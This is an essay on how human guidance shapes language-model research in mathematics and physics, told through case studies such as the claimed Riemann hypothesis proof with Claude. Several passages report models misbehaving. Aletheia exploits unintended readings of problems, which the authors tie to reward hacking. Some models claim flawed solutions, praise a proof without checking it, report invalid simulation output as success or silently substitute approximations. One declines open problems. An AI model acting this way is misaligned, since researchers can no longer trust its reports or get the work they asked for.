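# Language models as research collaborators: how much the results depend on human guidance

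## What guiding a language model in research involves

Mathematicians and other scientists now do part of their research with large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can answer written requests, reason through problems, write code and operate other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Some researchers work through a problem with the model step by step, as they would with a colleague, while others hand over the problem and come back for the answer. Both methods have led to new theorems, which raises the question of how much the person's direction adds, especially their intuition, meaning a judgement, not yet backed by proof, about which problem or approach is promising. Someone who asks only for a final answer may also understand less than someone who helps find it.

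### From a question to a checked result

A prompt is what the person writes to the model, such as the problem, some background and any instructions. The model's reply depends on its context, which consists of the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and any files the model has opened. Context has a maximum size, and when a long session exceeds it, the software compresses the older material. In their practical guide *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) warn that details get lost in this compression, so the model may go back to an approach that has already failed.

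In the simplest kind of session, a researcher chats with the model. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, gave ChatGPT an open problem in optimization. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful, correct steps. Ryu checked each attempt and put the good steps into a new prompt, and within days he had a complete proof.

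An agent is a model that takes many steps by itself between prompts, running code, searching papers or directing copies of itself (subagents). *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent divides a project into parallel strands of work while the user steers. Zimmer and colleagues explain how a session with an agent runs. The researcher first fills a folder with the question, the tools and data, and notes on earlier attempts. The agent asks about scope and how to measure success, then drafts a plan, a report and a to-do list. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent repeatedly tries something, evaluates it, writes down the result and moves on. Their longest session ran for over 20 hours without anyone intervening. The report and the to-do list also serve as memory, since the agent rereads them whenever it starts with a fresh context. At the end, the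 researcher still has a long document to check.

There are two main ways to check a mathematical argument. An expert can read it, or someone (increasingly another model) can translate it into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof, and the program either accepts the whole proof or points to the step that fails. This establishes whether the reasoning holds, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind.

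### Six forms of guidance

Guidance here means everything the person contributes while the model works. The word covers activities that have rather little in common:

1. Choosing the problem. Ryu picked a question from 1983, whether a certain fast method for finding the minimum of a function always converges. He had tried it before and knew ten people who would appreciate an answer.
2. Formulating it. Anyone who asks for whole-number solutions of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has to exclude zero, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a solution nobody wants.
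3. Suggesting a strategy. "Try induction on the number of vertices" gives a route into a statement about graphs and none of the proof. A short suggestion like this is a strategy hint.
4. Correcting errors midway. "The bound in step 3 fails for n = 2. Keep steps 1 and 2 and find another way on."
5. Keeping the model going. "You have checked the cases up to n = 6. Do 7 to 12 before you report."
6. Checking the output. A derived formula gives n(n − 1) pairs among n points. For three points that makes 6, but listing the pairs gives 3, so the formula is off by a factor of two.

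How a problem is formulated can affect whether a model answers the intended question. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open questions of Paul Erdős. Mathematicians could reach a definite grade for 200 of the answers. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading, which often made the problem trivial. Feng and colleagues connect this to reward hacking, which is raising the score by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, without doing the intended task. A clarifying sentence from a specialist would plausibly have redirected some of these attempts.

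Keeping a model going takes less expertise than any other item on the list, but it can still change the outcome. Zimmer and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask whether they should continue when the plan already listed more experiments. Agents also gave up on methods after ordinary software crashes. One ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". It later found that the code was building an unnecessary large matrix, and once that was fixed, the method clearly beat the baseline. Encouragement may also help. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University worked with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves a program over many generations, guided by a score the user defines. He told Quanta Magazine that phrases like "You can do this" seemed to help, though his team does not know why. This is his impression from writing many such prompts.

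Zero-shot prompting, which gives the model only the problem statement and no hint about how to solve it, involves the least guidance. But a person still chooses the problem, words it and checks the answer. Feng and colleagues report one paper, on constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights, whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia with no human intervention. Their record of the exchange shows a person posing the question for one family of groups, then a second, then a third. The description is accurate if "intervention" excludes choosing and wording the problem.

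Developers can also supply guidance in advance. In Aletheia, one subagent writes a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, and the cycle repeats until the checker approves the solution or the attempts run out. Zimmer and colleagues give their agents ten standing rules, such as changing only one variable per experiment and trying to refute a claim before reporting it. They wrote each rule after watching an agent fail in that particular way. So when an agent catches its own mistake, nobody has corrected it, but someone used their experience of earlier mistakes to design its setup. Many comparisons between guided and unguided work therefore actually compare live guidance with guidance written beforehand.

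### Levels of involvement

Several groups have proposed scales for the division of labour. In *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2024; published as a book chapter in 2026), Haase and Pokutta distinguish four levels by how much of the creative work the tool does.

| Level | Who contributes what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digital Pen | The person has all the ideas; the tool records or transmits them | E-mail, shared files |
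| 2. AI Task Specialist | The person defines the problem and its limits; the system computes | New Bell inequalities, which show that a physical state is truly quantum |
| 3. AI Assistant | The person says what kind of object is needed; the system finds one | Networks of around 800 nodes that answer a counting question in graph theory |
| 4. AI Co-Creator | Both contribute original ideas on equal terms | Two new ways of colouring the plane with six colours under distance rules |

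The levels are more useful as vocabulary than as a measurement. Haase and Pokutta acknowledge that all three mathematical examples come from Pokutta's own research and that the colouring system does not fully reach level 4. They place the chat models of 2024 at level 3, but none of the three examples is a conversation with a language model.

Zimmer and colleagues, Pokutta among them, later adapted the idea into five levels with different names and numbers. Their level 3 is a coding agent that does one task after another as the researcher assigns them. Their level 4 is an agent that follows a research plan for hours or days while the researcher steers and audits, whereas level 4 in the earlier scheme is an equal partner in ideas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and calls on researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability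 and scientific significance. This is sensible because an agent can work alone and still produce worthless results.

Rating a project's autonomy with a single number leaves out who supplied the key idea. Feng and colleagues describe a case in which Aletheia gave Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo an outline with the crucial ideas for a result about graphs, and Lee and Seo worked out the rigorous proof themselves. Feng and colleagues class this as collaboration, the middle of their three grades of autonomy. A project in which the human had the key idea and the model supplied an essential part of the proof would get the same grade, though it would depend far more on human intuition. Their other proposal, a short "interaction card" that lists who asked for what and who supplied which step, records this difference.

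### Three meanings of quality

Whether guidance improves a result depends on what the researcher wants from the result. It must at least be correct, which Lean or a careful referee can establish.

A correct result can still be unimportant, so Feng and colleagues rate significance on a second scale, from 0 (suitable for a contest or a student exercise) through 2 (publishable in a research journal) to 4 (a landmark of generational importance). Aletheia fully or partly solved four of the Erdős problems in their study that no one appeared to have solved before, but their own experts estimated that none of the four solutions would make a research paper by itself. Only specialists in the area can judge a result's significance, and proof checkers don't help with this.

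A third goal can be for a person to understand the result, which means grasping why it holds and being able to explain, simplify, extend or reuse the argument. Moradifam (2026) observes in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that people can now produce correct mathematics without going through the process that traditionally generates understanding. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) separates solving a problem from verifying the solution, communicating it, having other mathematicians digest it and working it into the standard theory. He notes that the Erdős database already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that several of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to verify them.

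The six forms of guidance probably affect these outcomes to different degrees. Choosing the problem contributes the most to significance and nothing to correctness, while checking does the opposite. Lean can do much of the checking. Midway correction improves correctness and also forces the person to read the argument closely. If models improve until nobody needs to correct them, results will be no less correct, but the researcher will have one less chance to learn why the theorem is true.

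### Dates and kinds of evidence

Any claim about what guidance adds applies to the models of its time, and models have changed fast. A complaint from 2025 that models need constant correction may have been accurate then but not apply to any model now in use. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but Henkel (2025), in *The Mathematician's Assistant*, recalls that experts had to translate the problems into code and that the computation took days. In July 2025 Gemini Deep Think reached gold working in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, while the best model that Henkel counted as publicly affordable scored about 32%. Henkel, writing that September, still called the resolution of major conjectures a distant prospect. In May 2026, as Moradifam reports, an internal OpenAI model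 disproved a conjecture Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Models publicly available that month solved seven of ten research problems with unpublished solutions in the second round of First Proof, a controlled assessment that Tao summarizes, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. On 12 August Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, correctly reported that AI had not proved the Riemann hypothesis, and by 24 November MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) was covering the proof.

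Much of the evidence on guidance consists of first-hand accounts. An account can establish that something is possible, and a good one shows what the person did at each turn, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues got a proof of a simple case from a model, saw in it how the general case should go, and sketched that for the model to complete. Vakil, whom hardly anyone is better placed to second-guess, told Quanta Magazine he believed he would have found the proof given enough time, then added, "I think so. I'm not sure." Published accounts are also selective. Tao complains that people report their successes but not their failures, and that they often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of human help. Feng and colleagues mention that OpenAI, by its own admission, used undisclosed human guidance to produce its answers to the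 first First Proof round.

A controlled test varies one factor and holds the rest fixed, for instance by giving the same model the same problem with and without a strategy hint. The execution–strategy gap, the finding that models carry out a given strategy more reliably than they choose a good one, comes from such tests. The design is sound, but the choice of problems can bias the result. Feng and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Think, which shares Aletheia's underlying model but lacks its subagents, the prompts for the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. It solved 8, using about twice as much computing. Human guidance cannot explain the difference, since the prompts were identical. But because the list contained only problems that Aletheia had solved, Deep Think could at best match it.

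Testers can use a research problem only once, as Feng and colleagues point out, because a model with web access can look up any solution that is online. They therefore resort to small sets of problems that someone else has chosen and already solved. These experiments leave out the choice of problem, which may be the form of guidance where a researcher's intuition matters most.

Experiments provide the most direct evidence about understanding because they assign participants to different ways of working and can then test what each person knows without the model. Surveys record opinions and personal estimates, such as Gómez-Serrano's that he spends about two-thirds of his time using AI. A thousand such answers would show how common the habit is, but not whether anyone's theorems had improved. Usage records are more reliable about what people typed, but they seldom show whether the model's answer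 was correct.

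## Mathematicians' accounts of closely guided work

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis puts all of the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, with a four-page note on how he and Claude had found it. This is the most famous problem that anyone has solved by guiding a model closely, so the note is worth examining in detail, although even specialists find it hard to follow. One of them told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's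 weekly column on mathematics and AI, that only the Lean code gave anyone a reason to take the note seriously.

### From a toy problem to the primes

Mathematicians can prove a toy version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials with coefficients from a finite number system stand in for whole numbers and the question about primes becomes a question about how many points a curve has. André Weil proved this version for curves at the start of the 1940s, using deep algebraic geometry. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof for one large family of curves. His method is to construct a function that equals zero at every point he wants to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if it vanishes at every point, there are at most 100 points. If it vanishes five times over at each point (a multiplicity of five), as (x − 3)⁵ does at x = 3, then each point uses up five of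 the zeros and there are at most 20 points. Raising the multiplicity lowers this bound as long as the degree doesn't grow too fast.

Mathematicians check a multiplicity by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was hard to see what multiplicity could mean for the real hypothesis.

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on this problem, and had tried to learn every tool he thought might bear on it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, his timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and opens with a determinant argument that OpenAI had just announced. Alpöge writes that he recognized Stepanov's method, without the multiplicity, in one of OpenAI's results. By about 19 October he had a very short proof of the toy version that depends on little more than the sign of certain terms. He describes his own contribution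 as combining two quite different ideas in the toy setting, one of them new. The new idea seems to be the sign argument, and the other Stepanov's method. On 20 October he chose a particular weighted count of the primes as the quantity to control.

Alpöge then had to decide where to look for the same pattern among whole numbers. He chose automorphic forms, functions with so much symmetry that their values on a small region determine them everywhere. Number theorists use them because they carry information about primes. Alpöge looked for a determinant that arose naturally in that setting. He writes that he and Claude were going to succeed once they had one that behaved like multiplicity two.

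To get higher multiplicity they used theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard operation that turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into an automorphic form for another, and each additional lift served as some additional multiplicity. Claude suggested chaining together about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make his fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. The number has a precedent, since Stepanov's method also needs a multiplicity of roughly the square root of the size of the number system, and Alpöge asks what else it could have been. But taking the analogy that literally means planning a construction far too long for anyone to write out by hand.

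From here on Alpöge was, as he puts it, out of his element. He has little mastery of automorphic forms on the larger groups in the chain, and Claude supplied the technical knowledge. So the division of labour doesn't quite match the execution–strategy gap. Alpöge chose the setting, but Claude decided the length of the chain, which was also a strategic decision. It is unclear who first thought of chaining the lifts, because Alpöge writes only that the earlier ideas "led us" there.

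Alpöge also writes that in guiding the work he may have built many strange and suboptimal choices into the argument, and he expects much shorter proofs to follow. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a few days later Alpöge bet that most of the argument, which fills some 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, would turn out to be unnecessary. A model that closely follows an expert's plan will reproduce any detours in it. Some of the excess here may equally have come from Claude, and a shorter proof along a different route would help to show where it came from.

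### Whether Claude needed Alpöge

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knows AI, steered the work throughout rather than typing "Solve Riemann" and waiting for the answer. Marcus quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy as saying that Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Marcus adds that the work relied on Lean and its library Mathlib, more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that a large community wrote over several years. Quanta Magazine leans toward the same view and contrasts the proof with other recent AI results, which did not seem to need an expert guide.

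Marcus wrote two days after the announcement, and some of his details are inaccurate. For instance, he describes a months-long collaboration on the hypothesis, while Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days. More importantly, he establishes that Alpöge guided Claude and concludes that Claude needed the guidance, but Claude may or may not have been able to do the work without it.

Other commentary suggests that human mathematical insight mattered less. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model, which credits Alpöge with persistence and good sense more than with mathematical ideas. He discusses it alongside OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a known open problem and one concerning a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. If models were solving hundreds of open problems,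 this one may simply have been next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. That expectation would make little sense if the proof had depended mainly on one number theorist's intuition.

Alpöge's own account is some of the best evidence that Claude can work without detailed guidance. He writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He could not have guided that work in detail before he understood it.

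The two sides are partly describing different weeks of the work. The account gives Alpöge the leading part up to the choice of automorphic forms, which fits Marcus's reading well. After that, Claude seems to have taken the lead. The remaining dispute is whether Claude would have found the starting point on its own.

There is a little indirect evidence on that. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis itself, had failed but had found a weaker result about the zeros. This suggests that the bare request was not enough in the summer. It is weaker evidence about the autumn, when OpenAI's determinant argument was available and Alpöge may have had a stronger model. Models may also fail to attempt a proof because they underestimate its chances. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave the proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and dismissed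 anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Someone had to decide that the attempt was worth six weeks. However, human forecasters gave odds that were hardly higher, and a developer could use a standing instruction to make a model persist.

Two kinds of evidence would do much to settle the matter. The full, dated record of the conversations would show who first wrote down each idea. Such a record evidently exists, because Claude searched the history to draw up Alpöge's timeline. The same model could also be run again, with no access to anything published after 6 October. One group of runs would get only the statement of the hypothesis, a second would also get OpenAI's determinant argument, and a third would get both, plus a hint to combine Stepanov's method with the sign argument and look among automorphic forms. If the first group succeeded, Marcus would be wrong. If only the third did,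 Alpöge's intuition would have been necessary for that model at that time. A few failures would prove little, since a longer run might have succeeded. Only Anthropic can do the experiment while the model remains unreleased.

### Who supplies the strategy

For smaller problems, some researchers have published much fuller records. One concerns AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classification rules into a strong one. Each training example has a weight, and in each round the algorithm picks the rule with the best weighted score. It then lowers the weights of the examples the rule gets right and raises the weights of the rest. Suppose the rule is right on 60% of the weight, so its edge is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. AdaBoost divides the weights of the correct examples by 1.2 and those of the incorrect ones by 0.8, which leaves each group with exactly 50% of the weight. The rule is now no better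 than chance, and the next round picks another. In 2012 Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle.

Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, shows that AdaBoost's weights don't always settle into a cycle. The counterexample joins two learning problems, with four and five training examples, and only the one with the larger edge is updated at a time. On its own, each problem converges to the same cycle, but at a different speed. A burst of five updates shrinks the remaining distance to about 31% in the first problem and about 45% in the second. For the two to stay level, the first has to receive roughly 40% of the bursts. The exact share is an irrational number, whereas a repeating pattern of bursts would always give a fraction, such as 2 in 5. So the pattern never repeats, and the weights can't settle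 into a cycle.

Finding this took about two weeks and more than a hundred prompts. Wang first gave three models the bare problem. GPT-5.4 Pro made the most sophisticated attempts. Gemini Deep Think often claimed solutions with flaws that it and the other models could spot immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly declined because it recognized the problem as open, and every model did this at some stage. Urging a model to keep pushing within the same conversation led to no real progress, in contrast to reports that encouragement helps.

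Splitting up the roles worked. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs. Claude read the accumulated attempts in a fresh conversation, summarized what they had and had not established, and proposed directions. The human side chose among those directions, restated the task when a model refused, and decided when to give up on an approach. Claude's first four summaries recommended simpler special cases that led to no progress. The fifth suggested either building a counterexample from two systems with an irrational ratio between their rates or proving that such ratios always obey a certain rationality rule, which Claude thought was probably false. When given the first option and explicitly told to pursue a disproof, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the construction.

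Wang counts the decision to push towards disproof, after several failed proofs, among the main human contributions. But a model had already described the route that worked and cast doubt on the alternative, so the decision required judgement about when to change course more than insight into AdaBoost. Part of that judgement came from pairing a solver with a critic. The solver, deep in a long conversation, tended to stick with a direction it had started on, while the critic, which started afresh each time, recommended a change much more readily. A coordinating agent could set up the same pairing without a person.

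Human work continued well after the idea was found. Checking the solution took more than a month, and Wang rewrote much of it for clarity. Exact rational arithmetic now confirms every finite computation in the proof. Later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reduced the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500, so the first version a guided model finds may be far from the simplest.

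Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, worked in a simpler way and got more of the strategy from the model. In *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, Dobriban (2025) writes that he and a coauthor wanted to estimate how densely data cluster around a given point when every observation has been shifted slightly. With ample data, the best achievable squared error depends only on ε, the typical size of the shifts. By 2023 they had proved a lower and an upper limit for this error, but the two did not match. For a density of the simplest smoothness class in one dimension, with ε = 0.01 and ignoring constant factors, the lower limit is about 0.002 and the upper about 0.046. They could not close the gap and did not know which limit to improve.

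In October 2025 Dobriban began pasting the theorem and its proof into GPT-5 Pro and asking for better bounds. The prompts included everything he had already worked out but no hint about which method to try next. For the upper bound, the model suggested following each observation along the straight line from its original position to its shifted one and adding up the changes on the way. Dobriban knew the theorem that makes this possible but had not thought to use it here. For the lower bound, the model proposed the Benamou–Brenier formulation, which was unfamiliar to him. It treats the change from one distribution to another as a fluid flowing over time. The correct value in the example turns out to be about 0.025, so both bounds needed improvement.

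Dobriban supplied the problem, a partial proof and the checking, and GPT-5 Pro supplied the techniques. His expertise was essential for catching errors. The model gave some incorrect references and skipped details that sometimes took him days to fill in. When he found a mistake, he explained it to the model and continued. He estimates that the work, which took a few weeks, might have taken several months without the model.

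### When the idea is human and the algebra isn't

Tan Bui-Thanh, an engineer and applied mathematician at the University of Texas at Austin, had the opposite experience. His problem concerns Hermite quadrature, which approximates the area under a curve from the curve's height and derivatives at its two ends. For y = x² between 0 and 1, the average of the two heights is 1/2. The slopes at the ends, 0 and 2, contribute a correction of (0 − 2)/12, which brings the total to 1/3, the exact area. The rule is not exact for every curve. If it uses the height and the first n − 1 derivatives at each end, the classical error formula requires the curve to have 2n derivatives. Bui-Thanh wanted a formula that required only n.

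In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) recounts a project that began with his own idea. He had read an elementary proof for the trapezoidal rule, the simplest case, that applies integration by parts backwards, and he guessed that doing this n times would give the general result. Two undergraduates spent about ten weeks working on it by hand. They solved n = 2 and n = 3 but found the general case too messy. In December 2025, short of time to review their draft, he turned to Claude and ChatGPT.

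The models were fast at algebra. One that had seen the students' solutions reproduced the cases n = 2 and n = 3, identified some of the equations as redundant, and solved n = 4 and n = 5 almost at once. Bui-Thanh checked these answers and found them correct. A model also found a mistake in the students' conjectured general formula by testing it on n = 3. But the corrected formula it then gave, after what it called a thorough verification, lacked the factorials in several terms. Omitting 1! makes no difference, but a term missing 3! is six times too large. Bui-Thanh caught the error, and the other model gave him the right formula.

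He also caught a subtler problem. When he asked a model to check one of the students' proofs, it replied that the proof looked correct and praised the work. The quick praise made him suspicious, and he got a check he could use only after asking the model to go through the algebra line by line. The proof was correct, as the first reply had said, but that reply was worthless as evidence because nothing in it showed that the model had checked the proof.

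A less experienced user might have accepted both the praise and the formula without factorials. Correcting the work midway made the result correct, and this took care more than brilliance. Yet a second model fixed the formula without any new idea from Bui-Thanh, so part of this guidance could be automated. Bui-Thanh himself supplied the question and the guess about how to answer it. He never tested whether a model would have proposed the same trick in response to an open question.

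### Using the model as a checker

Unlike these mathematicians, Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan mostly doesn't rely on models for substantial parts of his results. He writes in *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, August 2026) that he uses models fairly often but doubts they speed up his research by more than about 15%. The main limit on his progress is his own understanding, which depends largely on how much time he has spent thinking or talking to other mathematicians. Models save him time on code, diagrams and finding papers, none of which took up much of his time before.

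When models do help his thinking, they serve as what he calls sanity checkers. He works on something alone until he reaches a statement he isn't sure about, then asks whether it has a simple counterexample or a standard proof. He may have to explain a long list of special conventions, and a serious answer can take up to three hours. He accepts this partly because writing out the problem often clears it up before the model has answered. Scales of AI autonomy don't describe this arrangement well, because the mathematician does the work with guidance from the model.

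Pixton has also tried closer collaboration, in one case giving a model a statement to prove and a specific approach to use. It returned a proof in four steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed. The other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent several days trying to understand them and get the model to fix them, then replaced all three steps with a better argument of his own. He concluded that he should have kept the observation and ignored the rest. Unlike in the successful cases, the model couldn't carry out the plan, even though an expert had suggested the approach and corrected its work along the way.

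The kind of problem may explain some of the difference. Many of Pixton's questions ask for a good formula or a pleasant description, with no fixed statement to prove or disprove, and he finds that models have trouble with these. By contrast, AdaBoost cycling was a yes-or-no question, and Dobriban needed to make two limits meet. Timing may also matter, since Pixton described the models available before autumn 2026. He presents his notes as a snapshot and expects other mathematicians' experience to differ widely.

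### How far to trust the accounts

Tao's complaint about unreported failures applies here too. Pixton points out that the famous cases hide how rarely models succeed on problems that people have good reason to consider hard. Wang printed failed attempts alongside the successful one, which shows what went wrong but not how often close guidance succeeds. Wang acknowledges that the observations come from a single project, with no controlled comparison of models or workflows.

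Accounts also depend on people's memories, and increasingly on summaries that models write for them. Alpöge says that he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary for the parts where Claude is the expert, and that this summary might make no sense. He also expects to revise some descriptions of his own ideas, because Claude worked them out in a form that he now finds less familiar. Bui-Thanh told Claude what their respective roles had been, then had it rewrite his abstract and introduction. Claude therefore helped describe its own contribution, although Bui-Thanh reviewed every sentence and takes responsibility for the content. In a long conversation, it is also easy for people to mistake a model's suggestion from three days ago for their own intuition.

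Some researchers don't disclose their use of AI truthfully. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now mention AI contributions, and that the real share is probably much higher. Johannes Schmitt, a coauthor of a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told the magazine that people had published long technical manuscripts outside their own field that showed signs of AI writing but didn't mention AI. Companies can also obscure the human contribution. Since May, OpenAI has put no individual names on its mathematical results, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. A reader of such a paper may not know whom to ask about the prompts.

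Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he used a model that outsiders could not try. It is hard to say which way his account might be biased, because his employer benefits if Claude gets the credit and he benefits if he gets it himself. His generosity towards the model may be sincere, but it also benefits his employer. Dobriban and Bui-Thanh hold university posts and used commercial models, so other researchers can at least repeat their prompts for as long as the companies keep those versions available.

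## Accounts from physics and other sciences

Mathematicians who guide a model can have Lean check the finished proof. Physicists, biologists and engineers have no equivalent tool, so they have to do more of the checking themselves. Several have described in detail what that involves.

### A black hole and a warm-up problem

In 2025, Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, found hidden symmetries in an equation for how rotating black holes respond to the gravity of nearby bodies. These symmetries are changes that turn any solution of the equation into another solution, and they help explain why a steady tidal pull doesn't deform a black hole. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists, he describes testing whether GPT-5 Pro could find the symmetries without access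 to his paper.

He gave GPT-5 Pro the equation and asked for its symmetries. After five minutes it wrongly answered that there were none apart from trivial rescalings. He then opened a new conversation and asked the same question about empty, flat space, with the black hole's mass and spin set to zero. It gave the full answer in ten minutes. When he repeated the original question in that conversation, it found the correct black-hole symmetries after 18 minutes.

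The warm-up equation, set in flat space, has three symmetries. Sliding a solution along the axis gives another solution, and so does enlarging it. The third, less obvious symmetry turns space inside out, shifts it and turns it back. The black-hole equation has the same three symmetries in a less recognizable form. Let r be the distance from the centre, x the cosine of the angle from the spin axis, M the mass and a the spin. In the new coordinates z = (r − M)x and ρ² = (r² − 2Mr + a²)(1 − x²), the black-hole equation becomes exactly the flat-space one. So the warm-up contained the answer up to a change of coordinates, and it was also a hint that there was an answer to find.

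Physicists often set the mass to zero, so someone who didn't know the answer could have chosen the same warm-up problem. But they would have needed a reason to doubt the model's first reply, which Lupsasca had because he had already solved the problem.

This is weak evidence that hints help. He reports one failure and one success, and the successful run was also more than three times as long. A second attempt without the warm-up might have worked too, and only a controlled test with repeated runs could separate the warm-up's effect from luck. The same collection has a similar case, again with only one run without a hint and one with, from Robert Scherrer, also at Vanderbilt. He wanted a formula for the gravitational waves from cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. He had needed about six months to derive it for the even-numbered frequencies in the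 simplest case. GPT-5 Pro ran for hours on the odd-numbered ones until he stopped it. He tried again, mentioning that his own paper solved the even case, and had the answer in 40 minutes.

Later versions of Lupsasca's story differ. OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro found the symmetries in 18 minutes with "minimal guidance" and doesn't mention the failure or the warm-up. According to Latent Space's podcast page *Doing Vibe Physics*, the successful run took 11 minutes, and Mark Chen of OpenAI pushed for the second attempt and had Lupsasca prime the model. Lupsasca has since joined OpenAI.

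Lupsasca reports that later GPT-5.x models needed less help. His former adviser Andrew Strominger suspected that certain amplitudes for gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, could be nonzero where physicists had thought they were always zero. (An amplitude determines how likely a particular collision outcome is.) Strominger's team had a formula with 32 complicated terms and had made no real progress for over a year. Within a week ChatGPT found a special case in which the formula became simple, and in a fresh session it proved the result with a technique the team didn't know. The team then asked for the same research on gravitons, the proposed particles of gravity. The model produced 110 pages in about a day, while Lupsasca mostly said yes to its suggestions for what to do next. The physicists spent the next three weeks verifying the results, so almost all of the human effort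 in the graviton case went into choosing the question and checking the answer.

### What two experts had to know

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, asked GPT-5 Pro about an old, unexplained result. His lab had briefly treated human T cells, a type of immune cell, with 2-DG, a sugar mimic that stops cells from using glucose. Two weeks after the lab washed it out, the cultures contained many more cells of an inflammatory type called Th17, and nobody was sure why. Unutmaz uploaded the figure, and GPT-5 Pro pointed out that starving the cells of glucose had a weaker effect than 2-DG, so a lack of energy could not be the whole explanation. 2-DG also interferes with glycosylation, the process by which cells attach sugars to proteins. The model proposed that this weakened the cells' response to a growth signal that normally limits Th17 development. Unutmaz writes that his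 group, despite its expertise, had not thought of this.

Unutmaz's expertise still shaped the result. The argument depends on the low-glucose comparison, which his lab had chosen to include years earlier, and he could judge the answer partly because he had unpublished data. GPT-5 Pro suggested adding mannose, a sugar that restores glycosylation without restoring energy supply, and correctly predicted that this would reverse the effect. However, Unutmaz acknowledges that his lab had described this experiment in a preprint, which the model may have had access to. The model also predicted that the treatment would make engineered T cells kill cancer cells more effectively. This was a better test because his lab had confirmed the result but never published it, although a random guess between "more" and "less" would be right half the time. When he wrote, nobody in his lab had tried the drugs that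 block glycosylation alone, so the proposed mechanism remained partly untested.

Brian Spears, a fusion physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used GPT-5 Pro to find out how the density of fusion fuel should rise between its hot centre and its cold outer layer for burning to spread outward as fast as possible. With little intervention, the model wrote down sensible equations and turned them into a simulation within minutes. But the simulation blew up if the centre was too hot, and nothing burned if it was too cool. The model's own settings produced noise or invalid numbers, which it reported as successes. Spears spent a few hours finding settings at which the physics became interesting. He warns that the model also silently replaced detailed calculations with approximations that gave the trends he expected, and that working this way takes "a very confident physicist".

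To check that he had not been fooled, Spears asked for a theory that would explain the results. GPT-5 Pro derived a rule for the best density profile, and it came close to the simulated optimum. The theory relies partly on alpha particles, which fusion produces, travelling ahead of the burning region and preheating the fuel. But Spears's account includes what he describes as the complete code, and that code deposits the particles' energy where they are produced. It defines a function for how far they travel but never calls it. If this code produced the results, the theory partly explains them by an effect the simulation left out, so the agreement between the two is a poor check. Spears warns about silent substitutions like this one, but he seems to have missed it despite his vigilance.

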